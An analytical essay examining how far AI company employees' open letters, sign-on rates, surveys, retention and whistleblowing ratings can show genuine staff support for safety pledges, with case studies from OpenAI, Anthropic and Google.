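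The same people can also sign several letters. In The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), two people in the industry recalled AI workers joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. An outsider therefore can't add the letters' totals together, and has to treat a person's second signature as weaker evidence than the first unless the second letter makes a new claim.

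### Former staff, consultants, bosses and pseudonyms

The July statement was for employees, but some signatories have since left their companies. Jacob Coxon was on the launch list as an Anthropic employee and publicly resigned in September. Korbak, Wang and Balesni were listed as OpenAI employees, and the company later fired them. All four count as employees if the list covers people employed when they signed, but not if it covers only current employees. Either rule is defensible, but a sign-on rate makes sense only if the signatories and the headcount come from the same date.

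Ilya Sutskever is harder to classify. He left OpenAI in 2024 to run another company, Safe Superintelligence, and signed in July under its name. He is a current employee of a small developer, but most outsiders who recognise his name will think of OpenAI, and his inside knowledge of OpenAI is two years old. Former employees can testify about what a company did while they were there, sometimes more frankly than their successors. But if the company published the pledge after they left, they are outsiders with unusually good background knowledge.

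Former staff can also organise on behalf of current staff. The Irish Times reported that Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in September to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Its members could do more to make a pledge credible than people who only sign letters, since a company that broke its pledge would face an organised workforce. The size of this effect depends on how many members still work at the company.

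Consultants count as employees for some purposes but not others. The launch list describes one signatory, Ben Buchanan, as a consultant at Anthropic. A consultant might sit in on sensitive meetings or only advise on a single question from outside. Consultants probably aren't included in a company's headcount, so counting them as signatories inflates the share of employees who appear to have signed. One consultant among 533 signatories makes almost no difference, but a company that invited all its advisers to endorse a pledge could raise its apparent support considerably.

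Executives and founders raise a bigger problem. Dario Amodei and four of Anthropic's other co-founders signed the July statement. Their signatures strengthen a request to government, because they are asking for rules they would have to obey. The same signatures would add almost nothing to a letter endorsing Anthropic's own safety framework, because outsiders read such a letter to find out whether the leaders mean what they say, and the leaders would be vouching for themselves. Removing the five would lower Anthropic's count at launch only from 533 to 528. It would not remove their influence on other employees, who may feel that declining to sign something their chief executive has signed means taking a position against him.

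The distinction between staff and company also became less clear after publication. The organisers stated that signatories commented in a personal capacity and that their comments did not necessarily represent any company's views. Anthropic then announced its support for a petition "signed by our CEO, several co-founders, and senior staff", as thezvi quotes it. When a developer presents its employees' personal signatures as part of its own position, outsiders have reason to question how independently those employees signed.

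Pseudonyms and anonymity are different, although both hide a legal name. One OpenAI employee appears on the list as "Roon", the name he is well known by online. According to thezvi, he said he had signed with his real name and the organisers thought it cooler to print the pseudonym. So the organisers knew who he was, and he has a public reputation to lose if the statement embarrasses him. Other entries give only a single name, such as "Jun" at Google or "Shu" at Anthropic. An outsider could not trace these people or hold them to anything, and must rely entirely on the organisers' checks, as with the entries marked "Anonymous".

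### What share of staff signed

Raw counts of signatories favour big companies, so Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, worked out what share of each company's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July. He counted signatories by searching the statement's web page for each company's name, and took headcounts from LinkedIn. Thezvi reproduces his figures.

| Company | Signatories | Headcount | Sign-on rate |
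|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, against Trask's headcount | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Google, against the whole of Alphabet | 199 | about 183,000 | 0.1% |

The last row corrects Trask's "Google / DeepMind" row, which used a headcount of 10,219, far too few for Google. Thezvi read that figure as the headcount of Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's most capable models. But the signatories came from across the company. The launch list puts them all under Google, and they include a security chief in Google Cloud's media and entertainment business and an operations principal in product strategy. Trask apparently divided the number of signatories from all of Google by the staff of Google DeepMind alone.

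Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024. Dividing 199 by that number gives 0.11%, roughly an eighteenth of Trask's figure. The headcount is old and includes businesses other than Google, but any total between 150,000 and 200,000 gives between 0.10% and 0.13%. Using Alphabet's headcount instead of DeepMind's lowers Trask's combined rate for the three companies from about 4% to about 0.55%.

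The letter was open to staff from any part of Google, so by its own rules the whole-company rate is the right one. That rate is a poor guide to opinion at DeepMind, though, because its denominator includes many people who have nothing to do with advanced AI and may never have heard of the letter. Calculating DeepMind's own rate would require a count of its signatories, and most Google entries don't name a division. If all 199 signatories worked at DeepMind, its rate would be 1.9%, and if half did, about 1%. Trask's figure is therefore an upper limit for DeepMind, if the headcount is right.

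His ranking of the companies is more reliable than his percentages. Even at its upper limit, DeepMind's rate is below OpenAI's. It would reach OpenAI's only if all 199 signatories worked at DeepMind and DeepMind had fewer than about 6,000 employees, assuming LinkedIn's figure for OpenAI is right. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is larger still. With the same 546 signatories, Anthropic would need more than 16,000 employees for its rate to fall to OpenAI's.

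The LinkedIn headcounts may be inaccurate because people write their own profiles. Some forget to update them after leaving, contractors may list the company they work for, and others have no profile. Fast-growing companies could be especially hard to count. Page searches can also overcount, since a search for "Google" counts an entry reading "Google DeepMind, Google" twice and may pick up company names in the comments. Trask's counts exceed the launch list's by 13 for Anthropic, 20 for OpenAI and 8 for Google. New signatures that evening could explain the whole difference. If double counting explained it instead, the rates would change only slightly, to 9.6% for Anthropic and 3.2% for OpenAI.

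It remains unclear why Anthropic's rate was about three times OpenAI's. Anthropic's staff may be more worried about the pace of AI. Its chief executive and several other co-founders signed, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is not among the signatories named at launch. Anthropic is also the smaller company, so a request passed between colleagues may have reached a larger share of its staff. The first explanation would give an outsider some information about beliefs at Anthropic, while the others concern how the signatures were collected.

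### Whole staff, technical staff or the safety team

A letter's endorsement rate can vary widely depending on who is counted. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, including 1,500 technical staff, 60 of whom are on the safety team. If 540 employees sign a letter endorsing its safety framework, including 450 technical staff, 45 of whom are on the safety team, the company could truthfully announce that 11% of its staff, 30% of its technical staff or 75% of its safety team support the framework. An outsider should ask which of these groups can know whether the letter's claim is true.

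The whole staff is the right group to ask how the workforce would react or how the company treats people. If a developer promises that employees can raise safety concerns without punishment, a recruiter can report from experience as well as a researcher can. Endorsements from the whole staff add little credibility to commitments about dangerous-capability tests, which most employees never see.

Technical staff can better judge claims about what models can do and how fast they are improving. In a comment on the July statement, Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of the work every month and had significantly sped up his team. Alex Cloud, also of Anthropic, said he had written his own code a year earlier but no longer did. These accounts of their own work support the statement's claim that companies may be close to automating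 AI research. They are weaker support for the claim that an international agreement could control the pace of that research, which a diplomat might know more about.

Job titles make this group hard to count. Joseph's entry on the list reads only "Member of Technical Staff", which doesn't show his seniority, and hundreds of other people give no title at all. A search for "safety" would include an OpenAI recruiter who hires for safety research but miss Jan Leike, who is well known for his work on AI safety, because his entry gives only his employer, Anthropic. Calculating a rate for technical staff would require a staff list from the company, and the company could decide who belongs on it.

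The safety team is usually the best group for judging whether a company carries out its framework, because its members work on the tests. But it is small, and its membership can change for reasons connected with the pledge. In the example above, if five of the fifteen members who declined to sign then left the company, the rate among those remaining would rise from 75% to 82% even though nobody had changed their mind. To avoid this, whoever counts the signatures can fix the list of members before asking and count later departures separately.

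Even the safety team is too broad for some pledges and too narrow for others. Security engineers can best vouch for a promise to protect model weights, and they may work in another department. A promise to halt development concerns the people who allocate computing power and start training runs, perhaps a dozen in all. In a group that small, an outsider would learn more from knowing which of them signed, and what each was willing to put in writing, than from the percentage who did.

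## How endorsement is measured

Journalists usually measure staff support by counting signatures, because anyone can see the number. Outsiders can also look at what share of staff signed and who they are, or use staff surveys, turnover and outside ratings of a company's culture. Almost none of these measures involves asking employees whether they trust a safety pledge.

### Raw counts

A signature count is the number of entries on a letter at a given moment. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 staff statement to the US government, had gained nearly 200 signatures by the time Willison wrote about it five days after its launch. If the organisers' checks worked and everyone signed sincerely, at least as many people support a letter's text as signed it.

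A single total also doesn't show how unevenly support is spread across companies. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* described the signatories as employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but 47% of those on the launch list worked at Anthropic and about 5% at Meta.

Raw counts are most useful to outsiders who want to judge how much pressure staff could put on their employer. If 300 engineers threatened to leave over a broken pledge, their company would have a serious problem whether it employed 3,000 people or 10,000. A count of people who only support a request to government is weak evidence of such pressure, since they haven't threatened anything.

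### Sign-on rates and the people who did not sign

Andrew Trask put Anthropic's sign-on rate on the evening of the launch at 9.8%, or 546 people out of 5,567. This rate doesn't show how many of the other 5,021 disagreed with the statement, because a letter has no option for recording disagreement. Many of them may never have seen it. Others may have agreed but not got round to signing, disliked one sentence, or made a habit of never signing anything. Some may have kept quiet out of fear, and some were opposed.

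The share of recipients who signed depends on how widely the letter circulated. If only a fifth of Anthropic's staff had received it, about half of the people asked would have signed. Organisers could record how many people they approach, although they can't easily do this when colleagues pass a letter on.

An outsider who wants to assume nothing about the silent can still put limits on the true level of support. Let *r* be the share of the population who answered and *a* the share of those answers that were favourable. Then:

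- the lowest possible support is *r* × *a*, if everyone who stayed silent disagrees;
- the highest possible support is *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*), if everyone who stayed silent agrees.

A letter works like a survey with only one possible answer, so *a* is 100% and *r* is the sign-on rate. The table applies the two formulas to Anthropic's sign-on rate and to three invented surveys.

| Measure | Share who answered | Agreement among them | Lowest possible support | Highest possible support |
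|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with Anthropic's sign-on rate | 9.8% | 100% | 9.8% | 100% |
| Survey A | 70% | 80% | 56% | 86% |
| Survey B | 40% | 95% | 38% | 98% |
| Survey C | 90% | 65% | 58.5% | 68.5% |

The gap between the limits equals the share of people who did not answer. Survey B has the highest agreement among respondents, 95%, but too few people answered to establish that even half the staff agree. Survey C's results are enough to establish that, although only 65% of its respondents agreed. A company that publishes only the agreement figure therefore leaves out the response rate, which is the number outsiders need most.

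The true figure is unlikely to lie at either extreme, and further information can narrow the range. For example, if people who answered only after a reminder were less favourable than those who answered at once, the people who never answered may be less favourable still. The limits also depend on honest answers. If one in ten of the favourable answers in Survey A were insincere attempts to please a manager, the lowest possible support would fall from 56% to about 50%.

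### The rank and role of signatories

Some outsiders care more about who signed than about how many did. The Next Web wrote of the July statement that "The names are the story." The first ten people on the launch list, who make up less than 1% of it, all have leadership titles. They include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An Anthropic recruiter, an Anthropic public-sector account executive, and a content producer at Meta appear further down. A reader who looked only at the first screen would get a false idea of the typical signatory.

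Seniority is a rough measure of how much employees know about the company's conduct and how much power they have over it, which are more useful to measure. Safety frameworks sometimes give both to specific roles or groups. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the version of Anthropic's framework they assessed, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to train or deploy a model. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, though the company's leaders can decide without it, and the board can reverse their decisions.

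To measure endorsement by role, an outsider could list the posts that matter to a pledge before a letter circulates, then record which of their holders signed. This would be more informative than counting vice-presidents, but the people closest to a decision are often vouching for their own work. A Responsible Scaling Officer who endorses the way her company applies its framework is partly grading her own work. An engineer who ran the tests, and would have noticed if the officer had waived one, has less to defend.

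### Named and anonymous signatures

The launch list of *Pacing the Frontier* had 867 named entries and 267 anonymous ones, so about 24% of signatories withheld their names. The anonymous entries show an employer but not a job. They count fully towards the company's total, but they don't help an outsider judge whether the signatories had relevant knowledge.

People sometimes treat the share of signatories who stay anonymous as a measure of fear. In the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, six of the 13 signatories (46%) were anonymous. According to The Hill, the letter accused AI companies of using confidentiality agreements to stop staff from voicing concerns. The July 2026 statement asked a government for help, and several of the signatories' own bosses had signed it. It makes sense that more people would hide their names when criticising an employer, but the comparison is weak evidence because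 the 2024 letter had so few signatories. If two of the six had given their names, its anonymous share would have been 31%.

The share of anonymous signatures also depends on how easy the organisers make it to sign anonymously and how much people dislike publicity. It misses everyone who was too worried to sign at all, so a letter with no anonymous signatures could come from a company where nobody is afraid or from one where the frightened employees didn't sign.

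### Surveys of staff

A survey can let employees answer "no" and can reach people who would never sign a public letter. Anthropic has published several surveys of its own staff, but these cover what its models can do.

Some employee surveys appear in system cards, the documents developers release with a model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic included an "Internal model use survey" in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a similar one. In both cards, the survey comes straight after tests of the model's ability to do AI research. In the later card, these tests include one on training a language model and one on a compiler.

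In early 2026, Anthropic surveyed employees to help judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a capability threshold, the ability to stand in for an entry-level researcher. According to SmarterX, an AI education company, none of the 16 employees surveyed believed that the model could be a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months. They said that it could work alone for days but could not yet manage a week-long task by itself, and that it had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with an average of 152%. On a test of optimising code, the model reached a 427-fold speed-up, well above the 300-fold threshold that represented 40 hours of human work. SmarterX reports that Anthropic's decision ultimately depended on the survey.

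METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that one of the people surveyed never directly answered the question about replacing an entry-level researcher. The unanimous result therefore came from at most 15 direct answers, and METR assumes that Anthropic will revise its report to make this clear. METR also considered the survey little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and Anthropic framed them poorly for that purpose.

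Each of these problems would affect a survey about a pledge too. As METR describes it, the question was whether the chance of the model becoming a drop-in researcher was below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would be counted as not expecting it. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had answered no, about one in six of its staff could still have thought the opposite, because a random 16 would miss all of those people about 5% of the time. One person can also shift the average of a small sample. If all 16 gave a productivity figure and only one of them said 700%, that answer raised the average from about 115% to about 150%.

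None of the 16 staff members had to say whether they trusted Anthropic to keep its promises. Their answers still affected one of those promises, because its safety framework ties protections to what a model can do. If most of them had said that the model could replace a researcher, Anthropic would have had a much harder time arguing that the model was below the threshold for stronger protections. Staff who want a release to go ahead therefore have a reason to be cautious about saying so, and outsiders should allow for that.

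In August 2025 Anthropic ran a larger survey, asking 132 engineers and researchers how they used Claude at work. It recruited them through internal channels and direct outreach. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* put the company's size at 3,000, so the respondents were about 4% of all staff. The response rate was presumably higher, since the survey was only for engineers and researchers. People who use Claude a lot, or have strong feelings about it, were probably more likely to reply. Respondents raised worries about losing skills and jobs, which suggests that staff will say awkward things to their employer in a survey, at least about the product.

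xAI has written in its safety framework that it may survey its employees. As Stelling and colleagues quote it, the survey would ask for their "views and projections of important future developments in AI". Even if xAI carries it out, the results would be a forecast of the technology. They might warn the company about a danger early, but they would not tell outsiders whether staff think xAI follows its own framework.

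### Staff retention

A retention rate is the share of people employed on one date who still work at the company after a set period, usually a year. High retention is mild evidence that most employees don't think their employer is breaking its word, but they may also stay for the pay, for shares they have not yet received, or because they hope to change the company from inside. The most worried people on a safety team might stay longest if they believe nobody would replace them.

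Companies can calculate turnover in a way that makes it look lower, especially while they are growing fast. Suppose a developer starts the year with 1,000 employees, loses 150 of them, and hires 1,500 people who all stay. Its retention rate is 85%, but if it divides the 150 departures by its 2,350 employees at the end of the year, it can report that only 6% of staff left.

A company-wide retention rate can also hide departures among the people who matter most to a pledge. If a developer has 5,000 employees and half of its 60-person safety team quits, overall retention falls by only 0.6 percentage points. Outsiders would need the team's own retention rate, as well as the number of people dismissed, since dismissals lower retention just as resignations do. The reasons safety staff give for leaving, which a later section covers, can be much stronger evidence than the rate.

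Hospitals have long measured how staff feel about safety. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Patient safety culture* advises them to read culture surveys together with other indicators, such as staff wellbeing, satisfaction and retention. Retention can then serve as a check on survey answers. If 90% of a team say they trust the company's safety process but a third of the team leaves within a year, someone should ask those who left why.

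### Outside ratings of company culture

Some organisations rate how safe it is for employees to object. Stelling and colleagues call this "speak-up culture" and score it by reading each company's framework. Anthropic, which got 90%, promised in its framework a way to report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for reports about the officer. It also promised not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, also got 90%, while Microsoft and xAI got 75%. OpenAI got 25% because it mentions a whistleblower policy in its framework but does not promise protection from retaliation. Stelling and colleagues report that eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower, but five scored higher, so at most seven could have.

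These percentages measure written commitments. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more or less than its documents say. They scored only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

For one indicator in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), the Future of Life Institute rated nine developers' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, and gave a zero wherever it found no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. The other five companies averaged 1.0 or less.

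The two ratings disagree sharply about some companies. Stelling and colleagues rated OpenAI far below Anthropic, while the institute rated them almost equally, mainly because it also read OpenAI's separate policy on raising concerns, which has strong rules against retaliation. xAI got 75% from Stelling and colleagues and 1.0 out of 10 from the institute. Both had seen xAI's statement that employees can report imminent threats to government agencies. Stelling and colleagues credited it as a protection for people who report breaches of the framework, but the institute gave xAI no marks on that point and low marks or none on most others.

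A good policy may also do little for employees if the company behaves badly. Meta's score of 4.7 is reasonable by the index's standards, but the institute says Meta undermined its policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. To catch cases like this, the index has another indicator for reporting culture and whistleblowing record, which covers documented cases, the use of secrecy agreements, leaders' remarks about dissent, leaks, and safety-related departures.

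Much of that evidence is hard to interpret. The institute found no public record of whistleblowing incidents, disputes over secrecy agreements or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. It treats a low number of leaks as a good sign, reasoning that a healthy company settles problems internally, but a company where employees are afraid to complain would also have few leaks, disputes or whistleblowing incidents on record.

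The index publishes one grade per company for governance and accountability, with no separate grade for culture. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Expert reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, so outsiders can't tell how much reporting culture affected the grades. The institute acknowledges that its methods may undervalue safety culture because it is so hard to measure.

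The institute's best practice includes at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. This is the closest either of the two ratings comes to measuring endorsement, although the question is about freedom to speak, not whether the company keeps its pledges. The benchmark sets no minimum response rate. If only half of the staff replied and 70% of them agreed, true agreement among all staff could be anywhere from 35% to 85%.

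### What a sound measure would need

Outsiders would learn much more from a survey that a developer designed to measure endorsement. The developer would choose a fixed population, such as everyone employed on 1 March or everyone who worked on testing in the past year, and the denominator would still include anyone who left before the survey closed.

The survey should ask about the pledge itself, because nearly everyone would say yes to a general question such as "Do you support our safety mission?" A better question would be: "In the past year, did the company run every test that its framework requires before releasing a model?" Staff who aren't involved in testing need a "don't know" option, and the share who choose it would show how many employees know enough to vouch for the company's compliance. A second question could ask whether employees expect the company to keep the promise when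 doing so becomes expensive. Analysts should report the two results separately, because the first is about what employees saw and the second is a prediction.

Employees need anonymity to answer honestly, and they can trust it more easily if an outside administrator runs the survey. The administrator could send each person a single-use link and keep individual answers from the company, so the company would not know who had criticised it or who had refused to reply. Anonymity is harder to protect in a small team. If one member of an eight-person safety team gives a bad review, the manager may guess who it was. The administrator could publish results only for groups above a certain size, but would then have to combine the answers of the best-informed employees with those of others who know less.

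Health services already do much of this. The Clinical Excellence Commission's *Implementing safety culture surveys*, written for hospitals in New South Wales, keeps the questions fixed so that the results stay reliable. It suggests collecting paper forms in sealed boxes, and notes that the response rate determines how accurately the results reflect the culture. Britain's National Health Service repeats its staff survey and publishes the results. In 2024, 81% of the nurses and midwives who responded felt secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Safety culture in the NHS*. Among all staff surveyed, the share who often or always felt burnt out because of work fell from 34% in 2021 to 30% in 2024, a type of change that a letter signed once could not show.

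Repeating the survey would be especially useful for a safety pledge, because outsiders could compare employees' answers from before and after the company weakened its framework or came under pressure to release a model. The developer would have to commit in advance to publishing every round. Otherwise it would tend to publish only the favorable results, and outsiders would have good reason to suspect that the missing ones were worse.

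No developer appears to have published a survey like this. The Future of Life Institute's index, which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists no staff survey on raising concerns for any of its nine companies. It also gave all nine a zero for publishing regular figures on how well their whistleblowing systems work, such as the number of reports and how satisfied the people who made them were. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish annual whistleblowing statistics. Anthropic already asks some of its staff a set of questions for its system cards, and it could add one about whether the company ran the tests its own policy requires.

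## Pay, pressure and secrecy

Even a careful count of signatures shows only what employees were willing to sign. Employees who doubt a company may still endorse it because their savings are in its shares, or because their colleagues and managers are watching. Former employees may keep quiet because a contract forbids them to criticise the company. An outsider who knows which pressures applied can often judge how much weight to give the praise or the silence.

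### Shares and vesting

AI developers pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights that work like shares. Employees usually earn equity in instalments, known as vesting, and lose whatever has not vested if they leave. Best of AI, summarising a Business Insider report on OpenAI in late 2023, put base salaries there at $300,000 and up, and equity packages at $2 million over four years. If the equity vests evenly and holds its value, it is worth $500,000 a year, or about 62% of total pay for someone on a $300,000 salary. Someone who resigned after two years would give up $1 million.

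Vested shares in a private company are also hard to sell. Staff usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which investors buy employees' shares at a set price. Until then, much of their wealth depends on what investors think of the company.

A promise to halt development may reassure customers and regulators, and it costs shareholders nothing until the company has to halt. An employee with a lot of equity therefore has a financial reason both to praise the promise and to hope the company never acts on it. Her praise is weaker evidence than the same words from someone without shares. If she asks her own company to slow down, her request deserves more weight, because she could lose money if it does. She risks less by asking all companies to slow down together, since the leading companies might keep their lead.

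### The letter that demanded Altman's return

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, staff wrote to the directors threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported an early count of more than 500 signatories out of roughly 770 employees. By 21 November at least 725 had signed, about 94% of staff, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). By comparison, under 10% of Anthropic's staff signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI.

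The signatories had money at stake. Fortune (2023) reported that they were in the middle of a tender offer, due to close in early December, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The investors had not yet sent the money, and Fortune considered the deal almost certain to fail without Altman. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported more cautiously that his absence could jeopardise it. Anyone who planned to sell shares therefore had a financial reason to want him back, whatever they thought of him.

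The signatories also had other reasons for threatening to leave. They told the directors in the letter, "you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI". Some had visas that depended on their jobs, and Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, took their willingness to risk these as a sign of loyalty to Altman. That reading depends on whether they meant to leave. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), current and former staff told Business Insider that they had not wanted to work for Microsoft, which they thought bureaucratic. Wccftech, relaying the same interviews, called the threat a bluff and reported that some people had felt pressure to sign.

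The board was prepared to find out whether staff would really quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within days, so nobody learned how many would have. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped dismiss Altman, also signed the letter against the board. Staff had spent the weekend pressing him to change sides, and he publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal, so he may have changed his mind, given in to pressure, or both.

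Signing also became less risky as the list grew. If 20 people resign, they forfeit unvested shares in a company that carries on without them. If 700 resign, the shares may be worth very little even to those who stay, so resigning costs much less.

An outsider can still estimate how much pressure it would take to explain the 94% signing rate. Suppose everyone who wanted Altman back signed, and so did a share *f* of everyone else. Real support was then (0.94 − *f*)/(1 − *f*), which is 88% if half of the others signed, 70% if 80% did, and 40% if 90% did. So most staff wanted him back unless more than about 88% of the others signed. That seems unlikely, though the reports of pressure don't include any figures.

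None of this support was for a safety pledge, and the episode may have made OpenAI's pledges less credible. The board had a duty to the company's non-profit mission and could dismiss the chief executive, so it was one of the few bodies that could hold him to a promise. Later directors would know that staff with shares had defeated their predecessors in a few days.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign documents that included a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as saying that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested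 equity (quoted in Willison, 2024). Staff had not expected this, since employees tend to assume that vested equity is as safe as salary they have already received, according to a Vox article reposted by North County Cruisers. The article adds that equity often makes up most of an OpenAI employee's expected pay.

Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but his apology alone could not settle whether he had known about the provision.

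Later that month OpenAI told Piper that it was contacting former employees who had signed the standard exit agreement. It would release them from the ban on criticism and would not cancel their vested equity. The release covered agreements that bound only the employee, so people with mutual agreements could still be bound by them. Outsiders could not easily check that OpenAI had reached everyone, because anyone it had missed might still have felt unable to say so.

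These agreements mainly distort what outsiders can infer from silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety researcher leaves a company. When free to speak, she criticises it with probability 0.4 if it is going to break its pledge and 0.1 if it is going to keep it. Her silence is then 1.5 times as likely if the company will keep its pledge (0.9 against 0.6), so it raises an outsider's estimate that the company will do so from 50% to 60%. Now suppose an exit agreement deters nine in ten of those who would have spoken. The probabilities of criticism fall to 0.04 and 0.01, and her silence raises the estimate only to about 51%. An outsider who doesn't know about the agreement would still estimate 60%, and OpenAI's terms forbade former employees to reveal the agreement. If she does criticise the company, the estimate falls to 20% with or without the agreement.

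### A Right to Warn

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 4 June, less than three weeks after the Vox story. They wrote that staff were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks were still legal. They asked the companies to commit to four things:

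1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

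The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should try it before going public.

Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names. They included all four current OpenAI employees, while the only other current employee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name. The other two anonymous signatories had left OpenAI, which had by then promised to stop enforcing its ban on criticism. The remaining six former employees gave their names. The signatories cited a fear of retaliation, and the pattern fits it, although 13 people are too few to measure how common that fear was.

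They were criticising employers, not endorsing any, but their demands matter for how believable other endorsements are. If a company accepted all four and kept to them, its former staff would be free to contradict it, so outsiders could take their praise or silence more seriously.

### Letters that the employer approves

Management can also affect a letter by welcoming it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic supported the petition outright. OpenAI's statement, which thezvi reproduces, was vaguer. The company expected that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools for doing so.

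OpenAI may also have helped write the text. Altman told reporters the day after publication that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) instead reports him as saying that OpenAI researchers helped shape it. The letter would still be the employees' own if the researchers were acting for themselves, but if managers edited the draft, the company helped write a request that its staff appeared to make independently.

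Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic arguably risked little by signing, because they were supporting their employer's position and the government would have to do the work. The companies also stood to gain. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported experts' view that no company can credibly slow down alone, so the companies want neutral rules that bind their rivals at the same time.

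The ambiguous wording also made it easier to agree. In comments that thezvi reproduces, Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns AI could wipe out humanity, complained that readers might take "address emerging risks" to refer to models breaking out of tests, while signatories might be thinking of machines replacing people. Thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate, and defended it.

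On the other reading, approval commits the company. If OpenAI lobbied against these tools after saying publicly that the world may need them, it would embarrass itself and anger the hundreds of its staff who had signed. Approval may also encourage sincere supporters who would otherwise have been afraid to sign.

Both readings can be right. Company approval makes each signature weaker evidence of what that employee believes, but it also makes it harder for the company to oppose the request later. The commitment is narrow, though, because neither company promised to slow its own work. OpenAI's support for the letter is therefore very weak evidence that it will follow its *Preparedness Framework* when doing so is expensive.

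Employer approval explains less about signatories who went further than their company did. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. That is much stronger than OpenAI's statement, so his comment is better evidence of his beliefs than his signature.

### Preference falsification and compliance reviews

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In his account, people weigh their private opinion against the reward or punishment they expect for voicing it, which depends on how many others have already taken a side. Small differences in who speaks first can therefore lead to very different public outcomes.

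Suppose ten employees are deciding whether to sign a letter that praises their company's safety framework. The first will sign regardless, the second will sign once one person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten sign. Now suppose the second person needs two signatures instead of one. Only the first person signs. Nine of the ten might privately doubt the framework in both cases, but outsiders would see unanimous support in the first and almost none in the second.

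This is why the order of signatures matters. At OpenAI in 2023, at least 225 people signed after about 500 colleagues, roughly two-thirds of the company, already had. By the end, at most about 45 people had refused, so refusing would have been conspicuous to anyone who could compare the signatures with a staff directory. Employees who answer a private survey before anyone publishes a letter face much less of this pressure.

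Preference falsification can also weaken internal reviews of whether companies follow their own frameworks. A reviewer may soften her findings without being told to, because she works with the people she reviews, owns shares in the company, or expects managers to overrule her. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) can add to this pressure, because a large developer that does not comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A reviewer who writes that the company broke its framework creates evidence for the state's attorney general, so she may instead write that a process could be improved.

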